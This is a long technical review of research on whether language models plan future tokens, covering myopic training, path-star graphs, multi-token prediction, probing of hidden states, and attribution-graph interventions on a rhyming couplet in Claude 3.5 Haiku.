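Earlier hidden states help with later predictions, and probes can sometimes read later tokens from them. Wu and colleagues give two possible explanations. The first is pre-caching, in which the model prepares information that only later positions need. The second is breadcrumbs, in which the information that best predicts the next token is also what later positions need. An example of breadcrumbs is a model that recognises at "carrot" that the text is about food, which helps it predict the next few words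 and is still useful when it reaches "starving".

Neither explanation corresponds exactly to planning. A model might store the fact that a subject is plural because a verb ten words later must agree with it. This pre-caching would refute the next-token-only reading, even though the model would not have represented any later word. Planning can occur without pre-caching. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that represents "accountant" can use it immediately to choose "an". Whenever a later word constrains the next one, representing the later word lowers the immediate loss, so the diagonal terms reward it too.

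To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues use myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal terms. A myopic model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts the computation that produced those states to reduce errors at later positions. The model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but training doesn't reward pre-caching. The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss a myopic model can reach and the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. If the gap is close to zero, a model can do about as well with breadcrumbs alone as it could with pre-caching too.

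In practice, researchers train one model of each kind and subtract one loss from the other. The difference therefore also includes any extra loss from myopic training failing to find the best myopic model.

### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position the model receives a random number *xₙ* and a switch that is on with probability *p*. If the switch is off, the correct output is *xₙ* itself. If it is on, the correct output is a sum over the previous ten numbers:

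yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A network can solve this by computing sin(10*xₙ*) as soon as *xₙ* arrives and storing the result for later positions to add up. The stored value never contributes to the output at its own position, so this is pure pre-caching. Without pre-caching, the network must compute ten sines at once when the switch comes on, which is much harder for the two-layer transformers in the experiment.

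With *p* = 0.3, the loss was 0.003 under ordinary training and 1.03 under myopic training. A model that always answered zero would have had a loss of 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. With *p* = 0.01, a given number has about a 90% chance of never being useful, yet the ordinary model prepared for it and reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

Probes confirmed how the ordinary model did this. A linear probe could recover sin(10*xₙ*) from its hidden state after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because *xₙ* and sin(10*xₙ*) have almost no linear relationship.

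The researchers found a similar pattern in multiplication. They trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros are easy to predict, so the network can use those positions for other computation. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, while the myopic model did worse, with its accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers falling from 39% to 5%. These experiments show that a transformer trained with a loss defined position by position can learn to prepare for later positions, at least when the task strongly favours it.

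### How much ordinary text rewards preparation

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained models with the same design as the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. They used 4.6 million text sequences of at most 64 tokens.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the hidden states of a finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

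The myopia gap is 0.12, while the gap between the ordinary model and the one that cannot use earlier text is 2.05. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text using breadcrumbs alone. The third row estimates how much preparing for later positions worsens the ordinary model's immediate predictions. The effect is small, since a model that could leave all the preparation to another network improved its immediate predictions by only 0.02. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one near the start of a text, then fell behind as the text grew longer.

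The researchers then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million weights upwards, the gap grew with model size. They did not have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from published versions that had already had ordinary training. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from having to undo pre-caching that a model had already learned, and larger models may have had more to undo. These results are from 2024, the models are small by current standards, and the 64-token sequences limit long-range preparation. The trend suggests that pre-caching matters more in today's models, but it doesn't show how much more.

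In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in a much smaller model. They trained four-layer transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, which correspond to perplexities of about 13 and 27.

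The gap evidently depends on more than size. The two studies used different texts, depths and amounts of training, and Wu and colleagues define pre-caching as a property of the architecture and the data together. Optimisation may also play a part, since the myopic model that Rofin and colleagues trained on the board game Othello was much less stable during training than the ordinary model.

Pre-caching did not seem to matter for simple grammar in the TinyStories models. Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. The exception among the tested features was a token's position in the original story, which the models had to infer because they saw only 64-token extracts. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than immediate prediction did.

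Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, kept the reward for preparation but separated preparation from prediction. They added a special token after every ordinary one. The network predicts the next token at the special token's position and mostly uses the ordinary token's position to store information for later. If breadcrumbs were the whole explanation, both jobs would need the same features, and separating them would bring little benefit.

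The new design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes tested, from 53 million to 1.68 billion weights, and the gap grew from 0.042 at the smallest size to 0.068 at the largest. Much of this gain came from the extra computation. A control model that had the same extra step but did both jobs in one place improved on the standard transformer by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Separating the jobs therefore accounts for about 0.02, which was nearly constant across the five sizes. The two jobs seem to compete, but only mildly, and there is no sign in these results that the competition grows with scale. Much of the stored information may also be a record of the text so far that doesn't represent any later word.

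### Direct, pre-cached and shared signals

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are not the only ways training can produce a feature that does not help predict the next token. Rofin and colleagues choose one hidden state, at a particular layer and position, and split the gradient into three parts. The direct and pre-cached parts both pass through that hidden state, but the direct part comes from the next-token loss at the same position, while the pre-cached part comes from losses at later positions. The shared part does not pass through the hidden state.

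A language model uses the same weights at every position. If a computation is useful at position 40, training strengthens the weights that perform it, and the model also applies those weights at position 10. A feature can therefore appear where it has no immediate use, even if training never rewarded it there.

Researchers trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, for example, and examined how it represented the pieces on the board. Some pieces had no effect on which moves were legal next, so the model did not need them for its next prediction. It still represented them, though less accurately than the others. The direct contribution to these representations was indistinguishable from zero. The pre-cached and shared contributions were both positive, and the shared contribution was larger.

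Something similar could happen in a couplet. Finding a word that rhymes with "grab it" is useful at "starving", where the rhyme is the next token. The same weights run at the line break and might produce candidate rhymes there too, even if training doesn't specifically reward finding them early. The model may or may not then use those candidates.

The full method requires retraining the model from scratch, which is too expensive for a large one. For Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They took 14,565 features from one middle layer and deleted each one at tokens where it was strongly active. They then calculated the ratio of the deletion's effect on later predictions to its effect on the immediate next one. A high ratio marks a feature as mainly pre-cached. Features with very high or very low ratios were disproportionately related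 to code and formal structure. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had the highest ratio, plausibly because a definition constrains code that comes much later.

The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the same hidden states, and measured how closely each feature lined up with the directions those maps used. The correlation between pre-caching and alignment was negative, whereas it should have been positive if pre-caching explained why later tokens are predictable. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that lookahead in language models comes from "similarities of features needed to predict tokens at different positions", not from implicit planning.

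The first half of that conclusion is well supported for ordinary text. Knowing that a passage is about cooking helps predict both the next word and the fifth word after it, and a linear map will pick this up.

The step from breadcrumbs to "no planning" is weaker, because a breadcrumb can be a plan if the plan affects the next token. In the "accountant" example, deleting the "accountant" feature before the article would immediately change the prediction from "an" to "a", so the method would tend to class the feature as direct. The feature would also help predict the noun one place later, so it would count in favour of breadcrumbs even though the model had used a later word to choose an earlier one.

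The result may also not cover rhyme. A feature that matters only at line breaks in verse contributes little to a map trained on a broad mixture of text. The furthest map reached five tokens beyond the next one, whereas the rhyme in the carrot couplet comes about eight tokens after the line break. A negative correlation across thousands of features can hold even if a few dozen behave differently. The Gemma result makes it unlikely that pre-caching accounts for most of the predictability of later tokens, but it leaves open whether a model plans its rhymes.

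### The path-star task

Models may not learn to look ahead even when training rewards it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task that requires looking ahead and has an easy solution, yet models fail to learn it through ordinary next-token training.

The task uses a path-star graph, in which several separate arms lead out from one central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the starting point and a goal at the end of one arm. It must write out the path from the start to the goal. A graph with two arms might look like this:

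- 12 → 8 → 31 → 47
- 12 → 65 → 3 → 90

If the goal is 47, the correct answer is 12, 8, 31, 47. The difficult step is choosing between 8 and 65, since neither number shows where its arm ends. The easy way to choose is to work backwards. Only 31 leads to 47, and only 8 leads to 31, so the number after 12 must be 8.

Teacher forcing puts the correct number 8 in the model's input before it has to predict 31, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 8 and copy the other end. It can predict 47 from 31 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model quickly learns to copy, and from then on the later steps teach it nothing about how to find the path.

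Only the first step still requires foresight, and it is now very hard to learn. To get it right by working backwards, the network has to chain several lookups together. One wrong lookup makes the final answer useless, so getting only some of them right does not lower the loss. With 10 candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one combination in 10,000 would work. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from the first step alone takes time that grows exponentially with the number of operations.

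They trained several networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The networks included small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which does not use attention. All of them fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs their accuracy was about 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of arms. Choosing an arm at random would give the same accuracy, 50% with two arms and 20% with five.

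A further test confirmed the explanation. When the researchers supplied the first step of a randomly chosen arm, the model followed that arm to the end almost 100% of the time in nearly every set-up, whether or not the arm led to the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level accuracy on graphs of various sizes and finds that the first step is particularly hard to learn by itself.

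This objection differs from LeCun's, which concerns errors that build up over many tokens. On the path-star task, the model fails at the first real decision because training never taught it to make that decision. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) links this failure to the mismatch between training and use. The model learned the later steps from correct paths, but when it generates an answer, it must continue from its own first choice.

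### Changes to training that repair the failure

The simplest fix is to reverse the answer. If the model has to write 47, 31, 8, 12, every step is a single lookup that requires no foresight. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that this greatly improved accuracy, even for models trained from scratch. The networks could therefore trace the path backwards, but the order of the training text had kept them from learning to.

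Another repair, teacherless training, removes the correct answer from the model's input. The model receives the graph followed by identical dummy tokens, so it must predict the whole path from the graph alone and cannot copy from the previous step. In most cases this was too hard for the models to fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and solved new examples. They learned the later points on the path first, as one would expect if they were working back from the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently, but treats its successes as further evidence that teacher forcing is the cause.

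Multi-token prediction is less drastic. The model still sees the correct earlier tokens, but at each position it must predict several upcoming tokens instead of one. With two tokens, the loss at position *t* is

ℓₜ = −½ [log p₁(xₜ₊₁) + log p₂(xₜ₊₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from two separate output layers. At the starting point of the example graph, the model would have to predict both 8 and 31. It can't copy its way to 31, because 8 is not yet in its input.

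In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared next-token and two-token training on graphs with two arms. With 500,000 training examples, models trained to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy, while models trained on the next token alone stayed at 50%. After training, the two-token models generated text one token at a time, using only their first output layer. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) also uses only the first output layer for generation, on other path-finding tasks. Any planning ability must therefore lie in the layers that both outputs share.

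Huang and colleagues prove that when a simplified two-layer transformer learns a path of three points, training it to predict the goal two steps ahead directly teaches the first layer to attend to the goal in the prompt. The second layer can then learn to find the point that leads to the goal. Next-token training instead pushes the first layer's attention in the wrong direction, because the second layer has not yet learned anything that would make attending to the goal useful. The proof assumes that the layers learn in stages, but the researchers saw the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer.

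Multi-token prediction does not reliably solve the problem. On graphs with five arms, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that models predicting four tokens at once still failed. The only method to reach perfect accuracy there trained the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear. In a comparison on stories, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several methods that add extra predictions made next-token prediction significantly worse. That fits with the competition between immediate prediction and preparation that Monea and colleagues measured.

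The gains on other problems vary widely. Huang and colleagues trained models on Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and on 3-SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on Countdown and from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT. Some developers already use multi-token prediction in large models, including DeepSeek-V3.

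### Looking ahead by a word or two

The path-star task requires a model to look several steps ahead before it writes anything. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks that require much less foresight and have many acceptable answers. One of its illustrations is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever invents the riddle has to think of it first, because it connects shoes with spies.

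In the simplest version of the task, the model learns a set of invented families and must produce two siblings followed by their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. Under next-token training, the model sees both siblings before it has to predict the parent, so it can look up their shared parent. It has little reason to choose a parent in advance, and must instead learn which siblings go together. For a parent with 100 children, that means learning up to 9,900 ordered pairs of siblings instead of 100 links between parent and child.

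The researchers scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. They trained Gemma v1, a Google model with 2 billion weights, partly with the teacherless method. On two of the four tasks, it scored nearly five times as high as it did with next-token training alone. Models trained only on the next token were much more likely to repeat their training examples. However, the teacherless method helped a smaller model, with 86 million weights, much less or not at all.

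Next-token training failed completely on path-star graphs, but on these tasks the models did learn something. They needed more data to do it, and the researchers expect the difference to shrink as the training set grows. Current language models train on far more text than the models in these experiments, so they could have learned to plan a word or two ahead, though the result suggests that they learned it inefficiently.

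### From graphs to verse

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the path-star failure also affects story-writing. A backstory may exist only to make a plot's resolution possible, so a good writer decides on the resolution early. A model with the conflict and backstory already in its input can learn to predict the resolution without learning how to set one up. They expect such a model to invent conflicts at random and then force an ending onto them. This conjecture would be difficult to test.

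A rhyming couplet contains the same kind of shortcut. During training, the model is given "His hunger was like a starving" before it has to predict "rabbit", and the rhyme and context make the word fairly easy to guess. Training on the last word alone therefore does little to reward planning.

Partial foresight helps a model predict the words in the middle of the line. A model that knew only the rhyme sound, or had a rough idea of the ending, could still make slightly better guesses about the words leading up to it. If this raised the probability of "starving" from 1% to 2%, the loss at that token would fall by about 0.69, which is a large gain for a single prediction. Training can build on small improvements like this, whereas predictions of the first step on a path-star graph don't improve until the whole chain of lookups is correct.

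In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the path-star graph with a tree that branches at every step, so copying the next connection was never enough. Models trained only on the next token began to learn the task and improved with more data and more weights, although multi-token training still worked better in most settings. Next-token training can therefore produce foresight when decisions that need it are spread through the text.

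Verse spreads such decisions through a line, but it makes up only a small part of most models' training data, so the total reward for planning rhymes is probably modest. A larger network has more capacity to learn computations that help only rarely, which may be one reason the myopia gap grew with size in the Pythia models. Reinforcement learning, which can score a whole answer, might further encourage planning.

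## Reading future words from a model's hidden states

If a language model plans a later word, its hidden states should contain information about that word before the model writes it. Several groups have looked for such information since 2023, mostly in models with ordinary next-token training. They can often read the next few tokens from a hidden state, along with broad properties of longer passages, such as a paragraph's topic or an answer's length. It is harder to show that this information is part of a plan, because a hidden state that only summarised the text so far would also help predict what comes next.

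### Words a few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to support the prediction of "New", and they tested whether it also contained "York" and "City".

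Their simplest methods used linear maps. One map predicted the later token directly, while another predicted the final-layer hidden state at a later position, which the model's output layer then turned into a token. The researchers also moved the hidden state into unrelated hand-written prompts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue from there. Finally, they trained a prompt made of ten vectors instead of words to get the model to output the upcoming tokens.

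They tested each method at 1,000 positions in ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of cases where the method's top guess at the best layer matched GPT-J's own prediction.

| Method | Next token | 2 tokens ahead | 3 tokens ahead | 4 tokens ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant into a trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Transplant into a hand-written prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
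| Linear map to a later hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to a later token | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

For comparison, a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, scored 20.1% two tokens ahead. The trained prompt scored more than twice that, so the hidden state evidently contained some information about the token after next. This information was easiest to read in the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read in the last layer.

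For longer distances in the transplant experiments, the researchers supplied the correct tokens leading up to the target, so a test for "City" gave the model "New York" as well as the transplanted state. This probably explains why the trained prompt did about as well at four tokens as at two, and why the hand-written prompts improved with distance. The linear maps received only the hidden state, and their accuracy fell at every step. They are a better guide to how quickly the information fades, although a linear map can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

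Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and text at such positions is probably more predictable than average. Two tokens ahead, the trained prompt was right 95% of the time when the model was at least 90% confident of the next token, but only 26% of the time when it was less than 30% confident. In one of their examples, the hidden state at the end of "Marty McFly from" yields "Back to the Future". Because the title is fixed, a representation of the film that helps predict "Back" will also help predict "Future" three tokens later. Breadcrumbs would explain this result without any planning, and Pal and colleagues did not call it planning.

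Ma and Rui tested longer distances. They had models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text and trained linear probes to predict the tokens the models wrote. A prediction counted as correct if the token was among the probe's five best guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was about the same at every layer as for a baseline that used only how common each token was.

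In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. A probe at the line break predicted that word much more accurately than a probe predicted words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. Ma and Rui conclude that models represent future words selectively, when the task demands it.

However, the last word of a couplet is easier to guess than the eighth word of an ordinary passage, because it has to rhyme with a word the model has just read. Someone who knew only that earlier word could list five common rhymes and would often include the right one. A fair baseline for the couplets would have to account for rhyme, which a baseline built on word frequency does not.

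Comparing positions within the couplets is more informative. Probes at the line break did better than probes at the first token of the second line, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma 3, the largest gap at any layer rose from 0.11 with 1 billion weights to 0.38 with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest models had a clear gap. The line break therefore has a special role in at least some models. But Ma and Rui point out that the probes there may only be detecting the sound of the rhyme word, and in their patching experiments only one model relied on the line break.

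### Whole answers and coming paragraphs

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked much further ahead by training probes to predict six properties of a complete answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

| Property of the answer | Result of random guessing | Possible clue in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | No correlation | The kind of request |
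| Number of reasoning steps | No correlation | The difficulty of the problem |
| Animal introduced in a story, out of four | 25% correct | The setting and characters |
| Multiple-choice answer given after an explanation, out of five | 20% correct | The question itself |
| Whether the chosen answer is correct | 50% correct | How obscure the question is |
| Whether the model's verdict on a statement fits the facts | 50% correct | How obscure the statement is |

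The main experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and their base models. The probes, small networks with one hidden layer, beat random guessing on every property. They also worked on datasets they were not trained on, though less accurately. For example, a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems could predict the number of reasoning steps on another. Within each model family, larger models gave better results.

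Random guessing is a weak baseline because a person could beat it using the clues in the right-hand column, without knowing anything about the model's plans. A request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and a story set by a pond is more likely to introduce a frog. To show that the hidden states contain more than these clues, the researchers would have to beat a predictor given only the prompt, or one trained on the hidden states of an unrelated model.

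This problem is more serious because the models always chose their most probable token, so each prompt completely determined the answer. A powerful enough probe with access to the whole prompt could therefore predict every property perfectly by imitating the model, even if the model planned nothing. Dong and colleagues' probes were much too small to do this, and making them larger than 128 hidden units brought little improvement. The information must therefore have been fairly easy to read from the hidden states, but a simple description of the request might be just as easy to read.

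Dong and colleagues argue that the patterns come from learned computation, not simple statistical correlations, because they develop gradually through the layers. But the prompts for each task end in the same few template tokens, so before the first layer, the last position contains nothing about the particular request. Probe accuracy has to rise as attention brings that information in, whether it is a plan or a summary.

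They also asked models to estimate the length of their own answers in advance. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. The probes did much better, which could mean that a model contains a plan it cannot report. But the probes were trained on many prompts paired with the lengths of the model's answers, while the models were given at most a few examples. A probe could have learned how long answers to each kind of request tend to be, even if the model had no planned length.

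When Dong and colleagues tested probes at different points in an answer, accuracy for the animal and for the answer's correctness was high at the start, lower in the middle and higher again near the end. They suggest that models outline an answer, write it locally and then return to the outline. A simpler possible explanation for the dip is that information from the prompt remains accessible at later positions, so the hidden states there don't have to contain a copy of it.

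In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the next paragraph from the hidden states at the blank line before it. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. In one method, they transplanted those states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue writing. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to a list of 1,024 numbers summarising the paragraph, which a separate decoder turned into text.

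A language model then judged how well the recovered paragraphs matched the real ones. It placed 76% of the linear map's paragraphs and 43% of the transplant's in the same subject area as the real paragraph or a related one, compared with 4% of paragraphs written from the empty prompt alone and 51% of those written with the first ten tokens of the real paragraph. Specific content was much harder to recover. Only 15% of the transplant's paragraphs and 3% of the linear map's shared details and some supporting facts with the real one, compared with 79% when the model wrote the paragraph again from the prompt and everything it had written before that point.

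The empty prompt is also too weak a baseline. The original prompts named the title and topics of each piece, so a hidden state that recorded only the general subject would usually lead to a related paragraph. Comparing the recovered text with the previous paragraph would have shown how much of the match was specific to the next paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a complex probe might infer a plan the model does not have. The transplant method doesn't require training a probe, but it lets the model expand a bare topic into a paragraph it had not planned.

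They also tested text that changes topic, where this kind of match cannot come from the general subject. Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture. The researchers transplanted the states from each token near the blank line between the paragraphs and measured how similar the resulting text was to the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs, the average similarity was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They describe the model as "relatively myopic" because the new topic became readable only at the blank line, just before the second paragraph. In a related experiment, the prompt named both topics in advance, so the model could have taken the second topic from the prompt when it reached the blank line.

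Attempts to read an outline of the whole document before the model began writing gave weaker results. The general subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the recovered outlines shared at least minimal detail with the real outline. Either the small model had no detailed outline, or the linear map could not extract it.

### Mutual information between early and late states

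A good probe score may partly reflect what the probe has learned about the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University avoided training a probe on the later words. They trained small models on artificial tasks and measured how strongly the hidden states for the prompt were associated with the states from which the models later produced each token.

Hidden states contain too many numbers to compare directly, so the researchers compressed them. For one task, the states for a prompt came to about 590,000 numbers on average, and an encoder network replaced all of them with one of 256 codes. A decoder network tried to rebuild the original numbers from the code, which pushed the encoder to preserve the main differences between prompts. Another encoder gave each later state one of 64 codes. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred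 together and calculated the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes, and p(a, b) is the share of examples with code *a* for the prompt and code *b* for the later state. If the codes are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), so every logarithm and the total are zero. The total is higher the more one code reveals about the other. The researchers divided each result by the largest one in the same experiment, so the figures show how information changes with distance but not its absolute amount.

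One task was to continue sentences in an artificial grammar with 64 symbols. The mutual information was highest for the first token the model wrote and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. The other task was to find a path through a graph from a shuffled list of its connections. In this task, the mutual information stayed high along the path. On short paths, which had two points between the start and the goal, the prompt's codes revealed more about the second point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

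The short-path result is the stronger of the two. Each short graph had two correct routes and two false ones, so picking a route at random would succeed about half the time. The model trained on next-token prediction succeeded 92% of the time. The models in the path-star experiments never did better than guessing, but they had 200,000 training examples, compared with 16 million for this one. The long graphs had two correct routes and one false route, so a model that picked a route at random and followed it would be right about two times in three. The next-token model was right 60% of the time, so its high mutual information on long paths is weak evidence of foresight. A model trained to predict two tokens at once reached 85%.

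The prompt's hidden states also distinguished the correct route that the model did not take from a false route. The ratios for the unused correct route relative to the false one were all above 1, at 6.29 on short paths and 1.82 on long ones for two-token training, and 7.6 and 1.45 for next-token training. The model could have done this without comparing the two correct routes. Both end at the goal, so tracing connections backwards from the goal would pick out the points on both.

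Mutual information measures association, and two states can be associated because both depend on the same prompt. The list of connections determines which routes are correct, so any hidden states that preserved the list would contain information about the later points. With only 256 codes, though, the encoder could not store whole graphs, which suggests the points on the path were prominent in the hidden states. The codes may also have missed much of what the model represented, since the error in the rebuilt states on short paths was 75% of the size of the originals.

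### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show whether a model uses the information they found, and they call its causal role a primary challenge for later research. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animal stories by replacing the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The animal changed less than 30% of the time, and rarely to the expected one.

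The probe result held in only some other models. F1 scores for Qwen3 8B and 32B were close to those for Llama 3 8B, but scores for the other Qwen3 models were below 0.5.

Dong and colleagues could still be right if the plan is spread over several tokens, as Pochinkov and colleagues also suggest it might be, because replacing one token would then leave most of the plan in place. Hanna and Ameisen accept that if several features contribute to the choice of animal, an intervention would have to change them all. They also note that the replacement worked best in Llama 3 8B, the only one of their models that Dong and colleagues had studied. But if the model relies on information at other tokens, the probe's success at the last token is not evidence of how the model chooses the animal.

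Hanna and Ameisen tested only one of the six properties. The multiple-choice task would be a better test of planning because the model has to write an explanation before it gives its answer. If changing an early representation of the answer also changed the explanation to support the new answer, the representation would have shaped the words leading up to it. If only the final letter changed, the model would merely have computed the answer early.

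## The rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues started with a word that Claude 3.5 Haiku had written, traced which parts of the network had led to it, and changed those parts to see whether the text changed. A probe, by contrast, can only find information that a researcher has thought to look for. Much of the later research on rhyme planning responds to their study of the carrot couplet. Maar and colleagues, for example, describe the study as qualitative and propose simpler tests.

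### Tracing an output back through the network

A single neuron in a transformer's multi-layer perceptron layers often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably in part because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. To get more readable units, the researchers trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates these layers using units called features. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the layers' outputs and penalises it for using many features at once, so only a few are active at any time.

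They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The companion paper on methods, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, gives the equations. If **x**ₖ is the hidden state at layer *k*, the activations of the features at that layer are

**a**ₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ**x**ₖ)

where Eₖ is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder estimates the output of layer *m* by adding up the contributions of all features up to that layer:

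**ŷ**ₘ = D₁ₘ**a**₁ + D₂ₘ**a**₂ + … + Dₘₘ**a**ₘ

Each D is another matrix of learned weights. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 were active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

The researchers can then run the model with the transcoder in place of the original layers, but the copy is imperfect. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the best transcoder version matched the original's top next-token prediction on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts where the next token was very easy to predict. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may compute it differently.

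With the errors and attention patterns held fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is its activation multiplied by a weight. If a rhyme feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature, it would add 2 to the "rabbit" feature's input. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, traced back from one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program keeps only the features with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

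Researchers then read passages of text on which a feature is active, label the feature by hand, and group it with others that play similar roles. The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by raising or lowering the same features in that model. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of these interventions.

Some of these tests are close to circular. Suppressing a feature is nearly guaranteed to produce the predicted change in the features it directly influences, because the graph and the intervention use the same weights. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

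### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

According to Anthropic, the researchers had set out to show that Haiku did not plan its rhymes. They computed an attribution graph for "rabbit", the last word of the couplet. If the model had improvised, the main influences should have come together at "starving", where it predicts "rabbit". Instead, an important group of features was active at the line break, before the second line began.

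The path started at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et", which activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features were active at the line break and influenced "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, which raised the probability of "rabbit". Other features promoted words containing an "ab" sound, as in "grab".

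The researchers computed a second graph for "like", in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". The planned word had apparently led the model to choose a comparison, which is a natural way to connect a man's hunger to a rabbit.

Models often store information at punctuation marks and line breaks. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for harmful requests at the line breaks after a user's message, and they cite studies that found information about sentiment at commas and about dates at full stops. Storing something at the end of a line of verse fits this pattern, but Haiku is unusual in storing candidates for the last word of a line it has not yet begun.

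### Interventions at the line break

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku ended the second line with "habit" instead. The words in the middle of the line and the structure of the sentence changed along with the ending. The researchers had the model write the whole line again, using 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared.

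They also suppressed the original candidates and injected a "green" feature found in another poem. Haiku then wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it". If the model had represented only a rhyme sound at the line break and chosen the word at the end of the line, one would expect the new ending to rhyme. The injected feature evidently specified a word or concept, and any later check on the rhyme was too weak to reject it.

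Another experiment tested whether it mattered where the researchers intervened. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, then measured the probability of the final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. This is evidence that even a strong push toward "green" will not produce the word at every position.

The comparison between positions is not entirely fair. The "rabbit" features were active only at the line break, so suppressing them elsewhere left the plan for "rabbit" intact, and it competed with the injected "green". A better control would suppress "rabbit" at the line break in every case and vary only where "green" was injected.

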